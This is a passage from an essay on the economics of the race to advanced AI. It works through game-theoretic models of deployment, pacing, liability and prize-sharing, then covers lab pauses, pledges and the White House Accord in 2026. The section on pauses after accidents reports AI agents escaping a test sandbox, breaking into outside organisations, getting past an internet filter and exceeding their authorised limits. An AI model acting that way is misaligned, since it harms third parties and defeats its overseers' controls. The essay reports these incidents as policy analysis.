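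Suppose there is a chance q that a rival will deploy an equally untested system during that year. The rival would take the whole prize if its system worked, and a failure would cost everyone 80. Waiting is worth 50(1 − q) − 40q, or 50 − 90q, so deploying now is better if q is above 44%. If the rival is certain to deploy, waiting is worth −40, and the developer should deploy first even at an expected loss, as long as that loss is less than 40.

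Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of the race to AGI on this problem. Two players do safety research until one of them deploys. After τ (tau) years, the chance that the AI is safe is

$$\pi(\tau)=1-e^{-\lambda\tau},$$

where λ (lambda) is the speed of learning. At λ = 0.1 a year, the chance is 39% after 5 years, 63% after 10 and 86% after 20. This is Bostrom's curve with a starting risk of 100%, and by his formula a lone decider would launch after about 16 years.

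In Tan's model, a safe AI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and a disaster costs each player D. The player who comes second gets a share S of the value. The leader's and follower's expected payoffs are

$$L=(1-S)\,\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad F=S\,\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

If V = 50, I = 10, D = 100 and S = 0 (the winner takes everything), A's payoff from deploying after five years is 19.7 − 60.7 − 10 = −51. If B deploys instead, A gets none of the prize but still bears the risk of disaster, so its payoff is −60.7. A therefore deploys even though it expects a loss.

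The 60.7 appears in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect which is larger. A compares only the 19.7 it can expect from the prize with the 10 it has to spend. In general, leading is better than following when (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I. D does not appear in this condition, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. In the example, this effect makes deployment the better choice as soon as the AI has a 20% chance of being safe, which is after 2.2 years. Each player's expected payoff at that point is −80.

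Tan uses "suicide region" for situations in which leading is better than following but the leader's expected payoff is negative. Tan defines the region by the value of the AI, V, but if V is held at 50, the region becomes a period of time. The next table gives the earliest date at which the two rivals, a lone player and a social planner would each be willing to deploy. The planner adds up both rivals' payoffs and so counts the cost of a disaster twice.

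| Who decides | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Players who each expect the other to deploy | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| One player without a rival | 13.2 years | 18.3 years |
| A planner for both players | 18.3 years | 24.2 years |

The suicide region runs from 2.2 to 13.2 years when D, the severity of the disaster, is 100, and from 2.2 to 18.3 years when D is 200. A worse disaster lengthens the region but doesn't delay the race. The planner would wait even longer if it also counted losses to people outside the race.

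The pressure to deploy first grows if each player thinks it is more careful than the other. If A believes its AI is ten percentage points more likely to be safe than B's, going first is worth an extra 0.1 × D to A, so the worse a disaster would be, the more reason A has to hurry. Tan concludes that a limited accident would not slow the race unless it led to new rules, and might speed it up.

### How sure a player has to be

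The cancellation is exact only if the rival is certain to deploy at once and its AI is just as dangerous. Suppose that after five years A thinks B will deploy with probability p if A holds back, and A assigns a value of 0 to neither deploying. Holding back is then worth −60.7p and deploying is worth −51, so A should deploy only if p is above 84%. If D is 200, p has to be above 92%, so a worse disaster does deter a player who is unsure about its rival. At 2.2 years, A would be willing to deploy only if it were certain that B would.

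At any single moment in the suicide region, the players are therefore in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Tan assumes the rival will advance, because the race has already begun. He contrasts his model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published at RAND in 2025. In their model, the players choose before the race starts, and cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's assumption is more plausible over a long wait than a short one, since a player that trusts its rival this month may still expect it to deploy within five years.

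The size of the lead also matters, because fear of pre-emption is strongest when the players are nearly level. Suppose that in year 5 A can either deploy or let B deploy instead, and B needs two more years, which it will use for safety research. Letting B deploy would lower the chance of disaster from 61% to 50%, which is worth 11 to A, while being first is worth only 9.7 after costs, so A would rather let B win. If B needs only two more months, the extra safety is worth about 1, so A deploys.

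### Liability, prize-sharing and verification

Tan's remedies work by changing the payoffs. A liability that falls only on the player who deploys does not cancel out of the leader's decision. If the leader faced an extra liability of 2D for a failed deployment, its calculation would be the same as the planner's, and in the example it would deploy at 18.3 years instead of 2.2. A liability of 50, a quarter of that amount, would delay deployment to 9.2 years.

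Nobody could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone, so Tan proposes that developers deposit the money in advance and lose it if they deploy without independent safety certification. He admits that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. But in his formula, a developer owes the liability only if the AI fails. An uncertified developer would lose its deposit whether or not the AI failed, so the deposit can be much smaller. In the example, a certain loss of 32 would delay uncertified deployment as long as a liability of 200 owed only on failure.

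Sharing the prize with the loser also delays deployment. If the loser received 30% of the value, the players would wait 6.9 years, and at 38% they would wait as long as the planner. Tan refers to the windfall clause, but its money would go to good causes rather than the rival. To delay deployment as long as the planner would, the winner would have to give outsiders 76%, twice the loser's share, because giving to outsiders does not make losing more attractive to the rival.

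At a 40% share, neither player in the example would ever want to deploy first, since each would rather let the other bear the cost. Tan thinks it may be wise to share too much rather than too little, because delay does only finite harm, while the harm from a disaster could be unlimited. Bostrom's model gives a reason to doubt this, since people keep dying during the delay. A share that postponed deployment forever would be a mistake if the system could save many of them.

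Verification, meaning reliable checks on how far a rival has got, helps while the rival is far behind. If A leads and knows that B cannot deploy for three years, A can use most of that time for safety research. Near the end, verification can make a rushed deployment more likely. If B learns that A is about to deploy, B may rush out an unfinished system because it knows it is about to lose everything. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that B has less to fear from coming second. He argues this in words and does not include monitoring in his equations. A later section covers the further problems of verification between states.

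### Does the first player win everything?

Tan takes S to be close to zero because Tan expects the first AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage in research, the economy and war. The main argument for this is that AI could take over the work of improving AI. If A is three months ahead when this happens, and its research then runs twelve times as fast, A will have made three years' progress at the old pace by the time B reaches the same point. A could use that progress to design weapons, break into B's computers or build better robots, and so turn a short lead into lasting control.

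Three months might not be enough. Speeding up research does not speed up the construction of factories or a robot army by the same amount, and some experiments cannot be shortened. B might also steal A's system, or automate its own research before A had turned better designs into power over anyone.

Past leads have been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one measure of language models, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These figures count models, not companies, so a company can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own best model.

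Followers have also stayed fairly close. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. It puts the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. If the first AGI had a similar lead and nothing else changed, a developer would lose little by coming second. S would be close to one half, and nobody would have much reason to deploy an unsafe system to come first.

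But the record comes from a period when people did most of the research at every company, so a leader's better model did little to speed up work on the next one. Automated research could change that. In the example above, a lead of three months became three years' worth of progress. Followers have also been able to study the products that leaders release. A company that used its best system mainly for its own research could keep it secret, and an index of models that outsiders can test would not show how far ahead the company was. The short leads are good evidence that no company has yet had a decisive advantage, but weak evidence about whether the first company to automate its research would gain one.

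Short leads also leave little time for safety. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leader to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this requires no new authority and the delay ends automatically when a rival catches up. In early 2026, he thought it was unclear who was ahead and estimated any lead at a few months. A developer with a seven-week lead would lose first place if it paused for three months before full deployment, unless its rivals slowed down too.

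## When competing laboratories slow down by themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would both slow down without a government or contract forcing them to. The answer depends on how dangerous the technology is, how fast safety research moves, and how much each firm loses when the other advances.

### A moving safety threshold

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing at full speed) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability A is the sum of its past speeds, so with time measured in years, one unit of capability is a year's progress at full speed. Safety research makes systems safe up to some level of capability, and this safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, safety research takes two years to cover the capability a firm gains in one year of racing.

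There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, both face a hazard rate λ of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. This hazard depends only on the leader's capability, so the firm that is behind cannot reduce it by slowing down. Pausing doesn't end the danger immediately, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety research catches up.

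Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profits at the rate

$$\pi_i=e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j},\qquad \alpha>\beta>0,$$

where j is its rival. If α (alpha) is 0.10 and β (beta) is 0.04, a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 4%. If both firms advance by the same amount, both gain, at the rate α − β. Development itself costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to slow down.

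Pacing means holding development back so that safety work can keep up. In this game, once two firms have reached the threshold, they pace by advancing along it at speed g.

### Three levels of danger

Suppose that the firms are level and exactly at the threshold, and that the hazard is the same however far above it they go. If r is the rate at which they discount future profits, the value of pacing together for ever (P) and of racing together for ever (R), per unit of present yearly profit, is

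$$P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)},\qquad R=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}.$$

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard, λ, reduces their value in the same way as a higher discount rate. With r = 0.10, α − β = 0.06 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 1/0.07, or 14.3 years of current profits. Racing is worth 16.7 years at a hazard of 2% a year and 11.1 at 5%. The two are equal at 3%, and above that both firms are better off if both pace. In general, this is true when λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

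That 3% comes from comparing the payoffs from joint pacing and joint racing. It doesn't determine whether a race would stop, because each firm controls only its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing stops being an equilibrium only when λ is greater than (1 − g)α. If a leader at the threshold paces for a year while its rival races to catch up, the leader avoids a year of hazard. But it ends the year with 1 − g less capability than if it had raced, which lowers its profits by a proportion of about (1 − g)α from then on. When both firms pace, each recovers part of that loss because its rival is also less advanced, so the first cutoff is lower.

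With α = 0.10 and β = 0.04, the second cutoff is 5%.

| Yearly hazard in the example | General condition | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| 3% to 5% | λ between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% | λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The table covers only these two patterns of behaviour, under the assumption that firms respond to the current state of the race and not to its history. If the hazard grows as the leader moves further above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the growing hazard.

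When the hazard is below 3% a year, the firms are in a deadlock game, since both prefer a joint race. Between 3% and 5%, the game is close to a stag hunt: both firms prefer pacing, but either will race if it expects its rival to race. The width of this middle range is (1 − g)β, so it depends on how much a rival's progress hurts a firm. If α were 0.50 and β were 0.44, the lower cutoff would still be 3%, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 25% a year.

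In the racing-only range, a hazard of 2% a year means a 33% chance of disaster within 20 years, and disaster is eventually certain because the firms never stop. They accept this because a disaster would lose them only future profits, and at a discount rate of 10%, a dollar earned in 20 years is worth 14 cents today. A discovery that made advanced systems less dangerous could therefore make the outcome worse. If it cut the hazard from 6% to 2%, two firms that had been pacing without any risk would start to race.

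A faster-rising safety threshold works better. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 3% to 1.2% and from 5% to 2%, because the firms give up less growth by pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh find that a race can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as development, if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

### The leader has to give up its lead

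In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader slows down until the other firm catches up, and then both pace. The arrangement holds without a contract because if one firm breaks away from a tie, the other chases it at full speed, and the first ends up with the value of a joint race, which is lower than the value of pacing. Pacing also changes who controls the technology, as well as when it arrives, because it ends with two equal firms, whereas racing preserves a lead.

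Suppose the hazard is 4% and A is at the threshold with a lead of one year's full-speed progress. B needs two years to catch up, because A keeps moving at half speed. Letting B catch up is worth 13.8 years of A's present profits, and an endless race is worth 12.5, so A gives up its lead. But A would keep racing if its lead were larger than 4.6 years' progress. At a hazard of 3.2%, just above the first cutoff, A would give up a lead of at most about nine months' progress.

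A also has to believe that B will pace once they are level. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader paces until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leader's payoff is 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. Even this small loss is enough to rule out slowing down to test the rival's intentions.

Restraint can also come too late. If both firms are already above the threshold, they have to go through a dangerous pause before they can pace safely. At a hazard of 4%, the pause is worthwhile only if they have overshot by at most about one year of full-speed progress, which means pausing for up to two years. If they have overshot by more, they race even under the pacing strategy.

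The profit function makes restraint more likely in one respect, because profits rise smoothly with capability and no amount of capability lets one firm shut the other out permanently. A leader that expected a decisive strategic advantage would have much more to lose by letting its rival catch up.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's capability at every moment. In practice, AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of L years between building a capability and deploying it, and assume that a system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only at deployment.

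A firm can now race in secret for L years while its rival paces. It gains a lead of (1 − g)L, and once the rival notices and starts to race, both are moving at top speed, so the lead is permanent. With a constant hazard, the value of cheating is

$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda)s}\,ds+e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)s}\,ds.$$

The first part is the firm's profit while its rival is still pacing, and the second is its profit from the race that follows, in which it keeps its lead. If the hazard is between the two cutoffs, the firms keep pacing only if B(L) is at most P.

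At a hazard of 4% with α = 0.10 and β = 0.04, pacing survives any lag up to 9.3 years, because the firms hardly compete with each other. With α = 0.50 and β = 0.44, it survives a lag of only about seven months, so secrecy undermines pacing most where firms take the most business from each other. If the lag is longer than pacing can survive, the stag hunt in effect becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the hazard is at or above the second cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, but two firms that start level can also get stuck in a race, since neither can lower the danger alone.

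Fudenberg and Koh therefore think firms could benefit from letting an outside body, such as the evaluation organisation METR, watch their internal research. Rivals would then learn of a new capability sooner after it was built. Their assumption that an undeployed system is harmless is doubtful, since a system in internal use could also cause a disaster. In that case a secret race would endanger both firms sooner, and the rival would not know it had a reason to respond.

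Visibility mostly helps here because a firm can respond to its rival's moves, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race. The exception is an earlier model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a firm that stops developing can never restart. In that model, only further development creates danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race ends. Suppose the profit function is the same, with α = 0.10 and β = 0.04, and the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. Each firm continues for ten years, until the gain in its own profits from another year no longer exceeds the added risk. Either firm can then safely stop, because the other will see this and would no longer gain by continuing alone. If they had to stop together at a date that suited both, they would choose year six, when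 the hazard reaches α − β. The extra four years raise the total chance of disaster from 16% to 39%.

If news that one firm has stopped takes too long to reach the other, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. If the news arrives sooner, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that are unsure whether their rival is rational or will never stop. Every equilibrium is a race to disaster when the firms have little trust that their rival is rational, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when that trust is high.

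At intermediate levels of trust, increasing transparency can make firms less likely to stop before it makes them more likely to. A firm that will learn fairly soon whether its rival has stopped can wait to find out, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still. By this argument, an evaluator who reported on each company after a delay of some months could do harm, while one who reported immediately would help.

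### Three labs and a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a prize for commercial leadership and allows more than two competitors. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with a system that automates the engineering side of AI research and ends with one that is better than top human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its systems more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

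In the main scenario, three racing labs each spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share for all three labs to maximise their joint value, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation from the AI Futures Project. Gan describes them as a scenario, not as estimates. Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth either, so Gan sets that number to make racing labs choose 50%. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, and the 69 months is a result.

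Delay is valuable in this model because safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the usual 5% cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But the common rule allows only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. The labs still reach the end because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. After 69 months it has grown nearly 3,000-fold, and 0.06% of that is more than everything the labs had at the start. Companies seem unlikely to keep building data centres at that rate while hardly using them to improve their systems. If the rule is allowed to delay the end by at most 12 months, the best common share is 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

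### The contest and the ignored share of the hazard

Two things make the labs go faster than the common rule would allow. One is the contest for the prize. If lab n finishes at time Tₙ, measured in months, its chance of winning is

$$p_n=\frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T_m}},$$

where κ (kappa) is 0.075. A lead of one month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.08, and a lead of a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize instead of one third. The other is an externality. When one lab slows down, all three become safer, but the lab counts only its own third of that benefit.

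Consider a lab deciding whether to delay by one more month. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected value because the money comes later, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win, so 2.75% in all. Since it counts only a third of the added safety, it accepts the delay only if the total benefit to the three labs is at least three times as large, about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all the labs are delayed together and nobody's odds change, so a month of delay has to be worth only 0.25%. In symbols, with N labs, a monthly discount rate r and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, the racing lab's requirement is

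$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi=0.75\%+7.5\%\approx 8.3\%.$$

The next table shows what happens when Gan removes either cause or both. The 37 months come from Gan's formula for the arrival date.

| What drives the labs | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and ignored hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
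| Ignored hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe. If the labs already count all the hazard they cause, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. When labs ignore two thirds of the hazard, every reason to hurry, including the prize, has three times the weight. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the ignored hazard accounts for more of the gap.

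### Where the calibration fails

The model can't reproduce the race it is meant to explain if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. No value of κ then makes the labs choose to spend 50% on capability research. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month spent with a half-safe system is more dangerous, and slowing down can add as much risk as it removes. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months spend the maximum, 95%, on capability research. Takeoffs this short are plausible, since Gan cites forecasts for the same stretch of progress with medians from 9 to 18 months.

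The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Even with no prize for speed, impatience and the ignored hazard would then lead the labs to spend more than 50% on research. Just above that limit, the contest explains very little of the gap. Removing the contest first closes 35% of the gap when the chance of catastrophe is 15%, and 69% when it is 25%.

Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10%. If those figures applied to a full-speed takeoff, we would have to conclude that competition isn't what makes the labs hurry. Gan replies, reasonably, that a full-speed takeoff must be riskier than AI development in general, but how much riskier is a guess. The calibration also fails if a year's pause for safety research does much less good than assumed, or if nearly all the danger comes from having advanced systems and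 little from building them.

### More labs

With two labs instead of three, each spends 11% on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four or five, each spends the maximum of 95%, the takeoff period lasts 15 months and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. With more labs, each has more rivals to take the prize from and a smaller share of the hazard to worry about.

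These figures assume that the total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, a lab may do less research once there are more than three, but Gan finds that the total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five the calculations cover.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion but assumes a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide among themselves and then split between speed and safety. The more firms share the pool, the more of it goes to speed. This model better fits a merger or a break-up, where the same chips change hands, while Gan's fits a new firm that brings its own chips.

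Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, above which all of them race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, much like the players in Tan's suicide region. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but whether they make disaster more or less likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few firms. In an account of the work from the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they can pursue both safety and new capability.

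However, the effect of the number of competitors isn't settled. In an earlier model by one of the three, Polborn (2025), the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and each additional one makes them less reckless. A second competitor does harm in all of these models, but the effect of a third differs between them. This makes the question of control awkward, because a single lab would be under the least pressure to hurry but would also have nobody to share its power with.

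### Publishing everything

Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes its capability findings. All the labs then work from the same knowledge and reach each stage together, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. The share of the hazard that each lab ignored also disappears, because a lab's research now brings the date forward by only a third as much as if all three labs had done it, and raises the shared hazard by a third as much. Each lab therefore weighs the two in the same proportion as it would under a common rule. The labs slow to the pace of that rule without anyone enforcing it.

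This proposal differs from letting evaluators see how capable each company's systems are. No firm can have a lead in Gan's open industry, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see each other's progress but not use it, so a lead is still worth having.

Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short. Labs publish late, which gives them a head start until then. They also keep some research private. Finally, their published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The third problem is the most serious because the result depends on every competitor taking part in the arrangement. A foreign lab that read the shared research without publishing its own would have both, and the contest would resume with the open labs at a disadvantage.

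### One lab slowing down alone

If only one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule's limit of 0.06%, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power and, by Gan's formula, finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. A milder limit adopted by one lab achieves a similar share of the possible reduction. If one lab limits itself to 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

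Requiring more safety work without limiting speed has a similar weakness. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs respond by raising the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all that remains. The chance of catastrophe is then 54%, compared with 4% if they did the same safety work under a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

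UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of unilateral restraint, based on work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of N labs makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab is worth without it. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. With three labs, the threshold is a ratio of three, which is also the ratio Gan assumes in the main scenario, so the other labs there don't respond to a small slowdown.

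If one lab slows down a lot, its rivals respond somewhat, but it becomes much less likely to win the prize. Under Gan's contest formula, a lab's chance of winning falls from one in three to about 1% if it needs 69 months while its rivals need 20.

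## The attempt by AI companies to slow down in 2026

In 2026 the leading American AI companies had to decide whether to slow down when their rivals might not. For much of the year they talked about slowing down, and some stopped part of their work for weeks. How far this counts as restraint between rivals depends on what each company gave up, whether others could verify it, and whether they did the same.

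### A pledge withdrawn

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began 2026 with a safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

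Anthropic's old promise applied regardless of what its rivals did. The new rule is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Few companies could keep such a lead for long, since the top model in recent years has typically held its place for about seven weeks. The change did not slow Anthropic down, and its rivals could no longer count on it to stop first.

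On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on the possibility that AI systems will design and build their own successors without human help. Many headlines said the company had called for a pause. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, Gary Marcus objected that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it was unlikely to use, and called this "cost-free" rhetoric timed for its sale of shares. In a later summary, Anthropic said the research pointed to a need for tools to pace development, which supports Marcus's reading of the request but not of the motive.

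Anthropic also wrote that a pause would be hard to keep because AI training is much easier to hide than missile silos and "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". According to Jungpil Hahn in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, the company accepted that a credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to judge both, but specified none of them. Without an agreed condition for ending the pause, a company that saw its rival resume training could not tell whether the pause had ended or the rival had broken it.

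### A letter asking for the means to slow down

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that automated research might advance AI faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole frontier. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who thought a slowdown was premature could also sign.

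The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Elon Musk's company xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was notably absent.

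Signing the letter required no sacrifice from the companies and gave rivals nothing they could verify. If the companies are in a stag hunt, such a letter can still change behaviour, because a public signature from a rival's chief scientist is a reason to expect restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would have no effect. The signatories did not think goodwill would be enough, and wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist.

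### Pauses after accidents

The first actual stoppages had a different cause, a security breach in July. A swarm of OpenAI's software agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days after that run began, it started to release its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

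Anthropic also disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced the decision to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by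 Reuters.

During these pauses, the companies lost weeks of training and, in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, a product launch. Outsiders learned of the pauses mostly from the companies' own announcements, which contained little that rivals could verify. Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but each company was dealing with its own accidents. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it did not ask any rival to stop in the meantime.

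A company without competitors would also have had good reasons to pause, because agents that break into other firms' computers bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Mowshowitz had already argued that labs were spending too little on safety even for their own selfish interests, and that shifting towards it might increase their sales. The pauses are therefore evidence against the view that competition makes any stoppage impossible, but they provide little evidence about whether one company's restraint can lead another to do the same.

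Shelving a release is also different from slowing development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on development inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research, from longer safety tests before release. Only the limits on inputs count as pacing, because a lab can keep making its systems more capable while a finished model waits.

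### Amodei's offer and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei made an offer that did require a response from rivals. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower development until companies could credibly control their models. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* lists his three proposals: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide safety standards, and international cooperation that would include China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, but made no such commitment to slow down.

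Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk endorsed the idea by posting "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI, but did not promise to do anything. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, but a delayed launch is not pacing under ChinaTalk's distinction. President Trump rejected guardrails on AI and, according to Axios, said the only one needed was a strong and smart president.

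A company that embeds evaluators gives up some secrecy. Rivals may then learn sooner what it is building, which makes mutual pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This benefit depends on the evaluators being free to report what they see, and The Tribune asks how the companies would select them and whether they would be independent. In November OpenAI announced its own arrangement, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded". OpenAI thus matched, at least in part, the offer its rival Amodei had made about two months earlier. This was the clearest reciprocity of the year, but it gave outsiders a better view of the companies' work without limiting how fast either company could go.

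### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan summarises its terms. Each company is to have

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
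- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board, also independent, to review the findings.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Its signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. The Accord does not require them to publish the audits, so a rival may never learn what an auditor found. It was less demanding than Amodei's proposal and gained more signatures, including those of Meta and xAI.

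Gan argues that the Accord cannot slow the race because it leaves every lab free to choose its speed. Signing it changes neither the prize for coming first nor the share of the danger that falls on other labs, so each lab gains as much from speed as before.

Audits might still make safety research more productive. Gan calculates that if safety knowledge accumulated 25% faster and the labs kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond to the lower danger by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Making the four layers compulsory would not remove this effect, because each company would still choose its own speed. A voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because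 each lab would gain by breaking it.

The verdict follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout. This means no lab can slow down in response to an auditor's report or a rival's statement at a meeting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other in this way, and better information can turn a race into mutual pacing. The Accord might help bring this about if its signatories chose to share their audits. Its terms don't require them to, and Gan is right that the terms themselves put no limit on speed.

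### October to December

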